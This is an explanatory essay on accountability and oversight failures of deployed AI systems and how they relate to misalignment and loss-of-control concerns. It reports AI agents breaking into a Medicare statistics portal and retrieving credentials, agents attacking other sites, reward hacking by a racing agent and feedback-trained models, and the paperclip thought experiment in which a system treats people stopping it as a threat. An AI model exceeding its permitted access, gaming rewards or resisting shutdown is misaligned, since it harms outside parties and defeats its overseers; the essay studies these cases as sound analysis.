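# Governance failures of deployed AI systems and their relation to long-term misalignment concerns

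## What is meant by governance failure, misalignment, near-term and long-term

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to decide whom the police arrest, who gets credit and which job applicants reach an interview. Some systems, called agents, also use software tools over many steps with little supervision. People who study the dangers of AI disagree about which deserve attention first. Some point to the harm that AI systems already do and for which nobody is held accountable. Others worry most about very capable systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

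Police in the United States have arrested people because facial recognition programs wrongly matched their faces to suspects'. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) lists a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill on one such arrest. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a detective had to confirm the match and looked at it for ten seconds. The software company's contract forbids arrests on a match alone, the police department says it trusted the software, and the arrested man has no office to complain to. The program made an error, but most of what went wrong was in how people used and oversaw it.

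The other example is a thought experiment from philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Someone gives a system far more capable than any human the goal of producing paper clips. As Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) retells it, the system diverts resources from every other activity. People would want to stop it, which would mean fewer paper clips, so its own survival becomes a means to the goal and the people become a threat. The system works as built and has no malice toward anyone. In a small real case with the same structure, developers rewarded an agent for points in a computer racing game, expecting it to win races, but it went in circles collecting points instead.

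### The terms

A governance failure is a breakdown in the rules, duties, checks or remedies around an AI system, whether or not the system itself malfunctions. Two parties usually share the duties. The developer builds the AI model, and the deployer uses it in its own business or public service (in the arrest case, the police department). Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, can face sanctions for it, and must repair the harm. No one is accountable to the jailed man in any of these ways.

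Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, correct or stop an AI system in operation. The detective with ten seconds is assigned to oversee a system but lacks that ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a "human in the loop" as someone who reviews and approves an automated system's actions before they take effect. It defines automation bias as the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. This bias can make the human's review ineffective even where an organisation formally requires it. The glossary has entries for misalignment and loss of control but none for accountability, human oversight or existential risk, which is a small sign that the two concerns have shaped the field's shared vocabulary unevenly.

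Misalignment means that an AI system pursues a goal that differs from what its designers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues use a wider definition, under which the conflict may also be with the values of a community or of society as a whole. A system can therefore be aligned with its maker and misaligned with the people it acts upon. They describe two ways in which misalignment arises:

- Goal misspecification: the goal that people give the system is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that the answers were correct, and no better at producing correct answers.
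- Goal misgeneralisation: the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In the active form, the systems act to undermine oversight. In the passive form, people hand over so many decisions, or such opaque ones, that they can no longer intervene in practice. Bengio and colleagues write that the active form would require a system that has the capabilities to undermine human control, has a propensity to use them that way, and is deployed where it has the access and opportunity to do harm.

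*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets a lower bar. It counts a situation as loss of control when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, whether or not the situation is hard to reverse. It also cites a scale that runs from "deviation" (little harm, soon ended) through "bounded" loss of control (severe harm that people can still interrupt) to "strict" loss of control (severe and lasting harm). People who disagree about whether an incident was a loss of control may have different points on that scale in mind.

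Alignment also differs from control. Uuk and colleagues point out that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, but a misaligned system can also stay under control if the safety measures around it are strong enough. Governance therefore has a role even in the misalignment view, because somebody has to install and maintain those measures.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note that researchers concerned with present harms also use the term for threats to the existence of particular individuals or communities.

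### A failed task, a bad rule and a wrong goal

The word "failure" tends to cover three situations that are worth distinguishing. The facial recognition program failed at its task. More accurate software would have spared the man, but there would still have been no complaints office.

A program might stop a claimant's benefits after one missed appointment because the agency's rules require it. The program would be doing its task perfectly. If the rule is unjust, better software would only apply it faster, and the remedy is to change the rule or give claimants a working appeal.

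The racing agent is a different case because it was good at doing something its developers did not want. Making such a system more capable would not fix the problem and may make it worse. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake.

Governance can fail in all of these situations, since someone may neglect to test the software, review the rule or watch the agent. The situations can also be hard to tell apart in practice. If an employer trains a screening program to pick applicants who resemble past hires, one person may see a bad rule that the employer chose, while another may see a goal that is a poor proxy for merit.

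### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Writers on AI have often sorted these worries by time, calling the harms of existing systems near-term and the dangers of misalignment long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared the definitions in circulation and found that the two labels mix four dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones.
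- Impacts: whether it is with immediate effects on society or with effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether the issue is well understood or speculative.
- Extremity: whether effects of every size count, or mainly those that could be very large.

Each of these dimensions is a matter of degree. Capabilities and impacts both concern time, but the periods can differ because an old technology can have late effects. Certainty and extremity have more to do with why people choose a problem. A single writer may switch between dimensions. In a 2017 career guide, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mostly with much more advanced AI. Under these definitions, an issue that exists today and grows with capability would be both.

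A hypothetical credit-scoring program that marks down people from poor districts illustrates a question Prunkl and Whittlestone raise, whether injustices from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. The program's capabilities are near-term, because the software is ordinary. Its impacts may be long-term, if families who cannot borrow now have no house to leave to their children. The refusals are certain, because the lender's files record them, but the effect on the next generation is a forecast. The extremity of the harm depends on how many lenders use the program, and ranges from a private misfortune for one applicant to a large social harm across a national market, though nowhere near extinction. Classifying the case as only "near-term" or "long-term" would leave out part of this description.

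This confusion has affected real debates. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it is to work on the risks of superhuman AI now, which a survey about dates could not settle.

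"Long-term" has since become doubtful even as a description of timing. Bristow and colleagues objected in 2024 that the difficulty of controlling AI may cause significant harm within a decade, if it has not done so already, and that bias and discrimination will last beyond any "near term". Several people who hold the misalignment view now describe the danger as coming within years or already under way. On 16 September 2026, AFP quoted Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, as saying that humanity is "losing control" of the technology (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). In an autumn 2026 interview with CBS News (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*), he called on companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems. He gave no timeline in these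 remarks, but his call to stop implies that he thinks the danger will come sooner than the next century.

The written assessments are more reserved. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and called the timing unusually ambiguous. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies and found loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Their review covered models only up to mid-2025, a generation behind the most capable ones. The misalignment concern therefore still ranks low on certainty and high on extremity, but it has moved closer to the present on both time dimensions.

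### The words "safety" and "ethics"

Research on misalignment is usually called "AI safety", and research on bias, privacy and accountability is usually called "AI ethics". Bristow and colleagues find both names misleading. If "safety" refers only to extinction, it excludes the harm to people jailed because of a biased police system. Concern for people in the far future is also an ethical position, so "ethics" describes both kinds of research. They also object to using "misalignment" as a euphemism, because losing a job or a loan to a biased program is worse than a mismatch between two objectives.

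Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They argue that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, yet in practice treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal and reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The boundary matters because it affects who works with whom and whom politicians consult as experts. Because the broad definition covers every harm from AI, writers who use it still have to specify whether a problem is a false match, an unjust rule or a wrong goal.

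### How the dispute formed

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about control over machines in the early days of computing, but the present dispute took shape in 2014, when Bostrom published his book and the physicist Stephen Hawking, Russell and the researcher Max Tegmark warned that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, called it a distraction from real, current problems, and by 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum was describing two camps, "presentists" and "futurists". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people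 signed it, but other researchers objected that it overlooked harms the industry was already causing. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments took up the subject at their AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 but, according to Brookings, moved away from it in Paris in 2025. According to OpenAI, its agents probably carried out an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

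This history has produced several positions. Some researchers hold that present harms should come first, and many of them also make the distraction argument, that concern about existential risk takes attention and resources from harms happening now. Corporate lawyers and investors increasingly treat AI failures as a board-level risk, serious enough that a company's directors must monitor it as well as its managers. Russell and Bengio hold that misalignment is the graver danger. Another view, called accumulative risk, is that many smaller harms could weaken society and lead to catastrophe without a single decisive event. A person can hold more than one of these views, and Bristow and colleagues warn against sorting people into two camps. But they think much of the disagreement over urgency and money comes from different estimates of how likely people are to build agents they cannot control.

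## How accountability and oversight fail in AI systems already in use

Courts, inquiries and researchers have documented many harms from automated systems, and the same breakdowns recur in very different institutions. Organisations deploy systems without evidence that they work. People harmed by a wrong decision get no usable notice or appeal, and the official who is supposed to check the decision has no real chance to do so. It is unclear whether the developer, the deployer or the operator is responsible, or the organisation learns of the harm late and tells nobody. Most of the cases below involve several of these breakdowns, but each illustrates one especially well.

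### Use before evidence

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is best treated early. Hundreds of hospitals started using it before independent researchers had published much about its accuracy. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. It scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance and 76 to 83 per cent in Epic's own figures.

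The test covered a single hospital. Epic disputed the findings, and in 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Still, a hospital could have run a similar test on its past records before using the model, at no risk to patients. The software's role in a missed case of sepsis is also hard to see, because the family sees only that the doctors acted late. Without a test, people may never connect the harm to the model.

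### Robodebt: a notice that few could answer

Australia's Robodebt scheme left people to contest automated decisions without the means to do so. It used simple automation, not machine learning. The program compared two figures and divided one of them by 26, just as the department had set it up to do.

The Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt scheme, which the Australian government began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the scheme. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, explained that welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly figures. The department spread each person's yearly figure evenly over the year and treated any difference from the fortnightly reports as a sign of debt.

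An example with invented figures shows the error. Suppose a casual worker earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 for the year. In the other 13 fortnights she earned nothing, truthfully reported an income of zero and received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would have cut it by A$450. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights in which she received the benefit, or A$5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

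Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Its errors fell on people with casual or seasonal work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Before Robodebt, staff who saw a mismatch could ask the employer for records. Under the scheme, the department wrote to recipients instead, and used their average income if they did not reply or could not produce payslips that might be five years old. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal throughout the scheme, and some won, but a successful appeal corrected only that person's debt and left the method in place. In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge such rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no way to learn of them. The scheme continued for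 more than two years after his ruling.

The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. By then the government had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Some reports instead give the A$1.76 billion the government claimed, much of which it never collected. A Royal Commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia, then heard 115 witnesses over 46 days of hearings (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023).

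Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the Royal Commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality, and linked at least three suicides to it. Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote in her preface that she had expected to find out how such an unreliable method came into use, but was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public interest. The Tasmanian Times reproduced her preface in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

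The Australian government first settled with Robodebt victims in 2020. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* breaks that settlement down into more than A$720 million in repaid debts, A$400 million in unlawful demands and A$112 million in compensation, for 400,000 people. The victims went back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026, Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). This averages A$3,800 each. The total cost to the government now exceeds A$2.4 billion.

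Robodebt claimants should get their compensation before the end of 2026, and the government has promised a law to exempt it from tax and income tests, AAP News reported in *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The company that financed the lawsuit has gone to the appeals court over its own share, according to Caulfield (2026) in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

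Accountability for the scheme came slowly. The government agreed five years after it began to return the money it had wrongly collected, and the Royal Commission gave a thorough explanation after eight. Victims waited eleven years for a settlement that covered most of their compensation, and taxpayers paid for it. Sanctions have been much weaker. The Royal Commission used a sealed chapter to name people for possible prosecution. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it had no power to punish those who had left. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

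### Human checks that exist on paper

Robodebt recovered money with little or no human involvement. A common remedy for such schemes is to make a person approve each decision, and the American health insurer Cigna had that safeguard. Its software checked each claim against the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for the diagnosis, and flagged mismatches for a company doctor to reject. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that over two months in 2022 the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the account misleading and said the process sped up payment for routine claims, but a doctor cannot assess a patient's medical need in 1.2 seconds.

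In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe some human role in government decisions made with algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. He also concluded that the policies make matters worse by letting agencies adopt faulty software on the assurance that somebody will catch the faults. He proposed requiring agencies to provide evidence, before deployment, that their staff can perform the promised oversight.

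Nominal human oversight also affects who gets blamed when a system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a crash even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

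A self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and that the company supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but Uber had given her a task that people do badly because they almost never have to intervene.

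Recent experiments measure how well people review AI recommendations. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose among equally qualified job applicants of different races for 16 occupations. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from a simulated AI system that was either neutral or biased toward one race. People who worked alone or with the neutral system chose all groups at equal rates. When the recommendations were biased, participants chose the favoured group in up to 90 per cent of cases. Even some participants who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant followed them.

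These were online volunteers with nothing at stake, but faulty AI advice has also lowered the scores of trained doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which specifically taught them to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct advice from a chatbot. The other half could consult chatbot advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent. The sample was small and there were no real patients.

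The design of the review also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. When reviewers had to correct every error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many workplaces create the same incentive by letting employees accept the software's output with one click but requiring a written justification to reject it. Participants who distrusted AI caught more errors than those who favoured it, which suggests that employers could improve reviews by choosing and training reviewers differently.

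The evidence does not show that human review is useless. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of 106 earlier experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination brought gains where the people were already better at the task than the AI. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations tend to buy AI systems for tasks on which they expect the software to outperform their staff. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require deployers to assign oversight to competent people who know about automation bias, a standard the doctors in Pakistan would arguably have met.

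### Who answers for the harm

If a human check fails, the person harmed must find someone to hold responsible. The software company can blame the customer's choices, the customer can blame the software, and both can blame the employee who clicked "approve". *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American test of how far shifting blame this way protects companies from liability.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that screened applicants with software from Workday, and got none of them. He sued Workday for discrimination. The company answered that it was not the employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday could count as the employers' legal "agent" if they had handed part of the hiring to it. (An agent here is a party that acts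 on another's behalf, and the alleged agent is the company, not its software.)

In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join, which was a procedural step. Class certification was still pending in late September 2026, according to the consultancy Thoughtworks. If the theory succeeds, a vendor could no longer avoid liability simply because its customers configured the tool. But more than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminated.

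In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The ruling is final, but it comes from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts. It was also an easy case, because Moffatt had a screenshot, a price difference and one obvious defendant.

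Causation is much harder to prove when a chatbot's words may have influenced a person over months. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech; doing so might have ended the case. The companies involved agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case in January 2026 without a judgment on liability, so the suit showed only that such claims can survive a first challenge.

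The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in 2025 and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and attributes the harm to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. *From murders to suicides*, a November 2026 Hindustan Times survey of the suits against the company, reports the claim and the denial but no ruling.

Plaintiffs in newer cases have begun to use the developer's own rules as evidence. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they point out that under OpenAI's published rulebook, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance on medical advice has less force. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew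 how to set a firm limit and chose not to set one for medical advice. OpenAI had not yet answered in court, and the claims are unproven.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October.

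The new Product Liability Directive remains, and is due to apply to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would help a family in a case like Raine's, since the directive covers death and medically recognised psychological harm.

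The directive would do little for most of the other people in this section, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A rejected job applicant, a misinformed airline passenger or a person with a false welfare debt would have to rely on other laws. Fault would have been the natural basis for their claims, and the withdrawn directive was meant to make it easier to prove.

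### The Medicare portal: telling the victim late

Lawsuits also require the injured party to know that something happened. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model was supposed to answer questions from published statistics, and one asked how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The model first tried and failed to access non-public data at a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, early on 19 June Australian time.

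OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident at first. It began to review its past training runs only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

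The Australian government learned of the break-in 83 days after it happened. For about 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its own agent had done. For at least 29 more, it knew but told nobody in Australia. The government was responsible for the further days of delay. A legal duty to notify would have shortened the second period but not the first, which OpenAI could have shortened only by monitoring its agents while they worked.

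The first notice was also wrong about credentials. In that email, OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. OpenAI's later statement, summarised in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. An agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to change its passwords. OpenAI has maintained that the model did not access individual patients' records.

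OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to inform people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The agency whose portal the agent had entered therefore depended on the company responsible to tell it about the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and to review its agents' tests back to November 2025.

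An earlier incident makes it harder to attribute the delay to inexperience. A swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported that the company acknowledged it needed to expand its disclosure practices and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training, evaluation or deployment.

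OpenAI was right that there was no standard for reporting breaches. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting a breach was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory reporting and a regulator that could impose significant penalties.

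The official recommendation is more cautious than his announcement. It is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a news site that tracks AI incidents. The review also suggests legally protecting developers who disclose near misses, and possibly making it an offence to fail to prevent harm by one's AI model. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027 but has not published the review's findings. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the portal.

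The case also makes it harder to separate systems in use from systems under test. The public could not use this model, and OpenAI regarded the work as training. But OpenAI had connected the agent to the open internet, so it acted on networks belonging to people who had no part in the test.

### What incident databases can and cannot show

These cases are weak evidence of how common such failures are. Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents. The volunteers and editors of the AI Incident Database collect reports, mostly from the press, and group those about the same event into one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that searches news articles automatically. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, an increase of 56.4 per cent on the year before. People often cite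 figures like these as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous.

A count of press reports depends on how often AI systems cause harm, how many people use them, how much attention journalists pay to the subject, and how diligently database editors add entries. As an invented example, suppose databases record 100 incidents in a year with one billion uses of AI, and 200 the next year with four billion. The count would have doubled even though the rate per use had halved. No public source gives the number of uses, so nobody can calculate the real rate.

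Incident counts for past years also change as editors add cases that surfaced later. The 2024 edition of the Stanford report listed 123 incidents for 2023, but the growth rate in the 2025 edition implies about 149 for that year. Because the most recent year always lacks its late reports, comparing it with earlier years tends to understate the increase, while growing press interest has the opposite effect.

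Incident counts also hide the size of each incident. The AI Incident Database lists Robodebt, a scheme that demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, as one incident, and it lists a chatbot's embarrassing answer the same way. Comparing totals gives both the same weight.

Incident databases omit failures that nobody notices. Between June and September 2026, no database could have recorded the Medicare break-in, because the victim did not know of it. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, after searching its own logs, which costs it more than US$500,000 a day. Databases also would not individually list the hospital patients whose sepsis the software missed, or most of the job applicants whom a screening program rejected.

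The databases are still useful for proving that a kind of failure can happen, since one documented incident is enough. Repeated entries of the same kind, such as wrongful arrests after false face matches, show that organisations have not learned from the first. The total is also a rough minimum for the number of known failures, provided that the editors have checked their sources. To estimate a rate, researchers would need companies to report incidents under a common definition and disclose how much people use their systems. They could then compare incidents with usage, as aviation authorities compare accidents with flights. Australia's plans cover incident reporting, but the published recommendations do not cover usage.

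## The view that present harms should come first

Many researchers and campaigners think AI policy should begin with the people whom automated systems have already harmed. They argue that courts, journalists and researchers have documented these harms, that identifiable people and companies cause them, and that tools to reduce them already exist. They add that stories about runaway machines shift the blame from those companies to the technology. They conclude that politicians and funders, who have limited attention and money, should spend them on problems they know exist and know how to address. Only this conclusion depends on whether concern about one danger takes resources from another, which is an empirical question.

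### The 2023 statement

The classic version of this view is a reply to the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, answered within days in a statement from Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023).

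They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way. Companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to build products that enriched a few firms. Synthetic media were reproducing oppression and polluting the information people rely on. Power was becoming more concentrated, which made inequality worse. The four wanted the people most affected to have a say, among them immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had used, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output.

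They also objected to phrases in the letter such as "powerful digital minds", arguing that such language leads people to trust a chatbot's output uncritically and to hold the software responsible for it. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They called for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their products produce. They saw the race to build larger models as a series of business decisions that regulation could change, so they thought it was wrong to focus, as the letter did, on how fast the race should go.

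Mitchell made the moral argument in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Someone who has already lost a benefit or a job to faulty software waits longer for a remedy with every month that politicians spend on something else.

### AlgorithmWatch's more moderate version

People can put present harms first without dismissing the long term. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that future people matter, but they reject a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities. They mainly criticise longtermism, which they define as the idea that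 effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now.

Some critics complain that people who treat AGI as inevitable skip a political choice. These people debate how to align it, although citizens could still ask whether they want it, who should build it and under what limits.

Another complaint is that the arithmetic used to put extinction risk first relies on people's judgements about something that has never happened, rather than on observed frequencies. Suppose a policy is judged to cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, it would save 80 million lives on average. Adding a trillion people who might live later raises the figure by ten billion, which no programme to correct welfare debts could match. But if the true reduction were a thousandth of a percentage point, the 80 million would shrink to 80,000.

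Loi and colleagues add that the expected-value calculation is less neutral than it looks. Many people think that a wrongful arrest violates a right, and that benefits to others cannot cancel the wrong. The calculation can only count the arrest as a very small number. They say that research on present and future risks could in principle inform each other, but not while one side uses a method that guarantees its own concern always takes priority.

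These objections are strong against anyone who relies on trillions of future people. They are weaker against those who fear a catastrophe within years, because the 80,000 people in the example are already alive. Bengio's recent warnings are about the near future and do not depend on counting trillions of future people.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral researcher there, reach similar priorities, but they base them on a forecast in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

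New AI methods take effect slowly because someone has to build a product from them, people have to adopt the product, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost 40 years, until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

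Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite Epic's sepsis model, which partly predicted the disease from its treatment because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They argue that the difficulty of catching such errors slows the adoption of complex models in medicine and similar fields. But hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's model anyway, so the example also counts against their argument.

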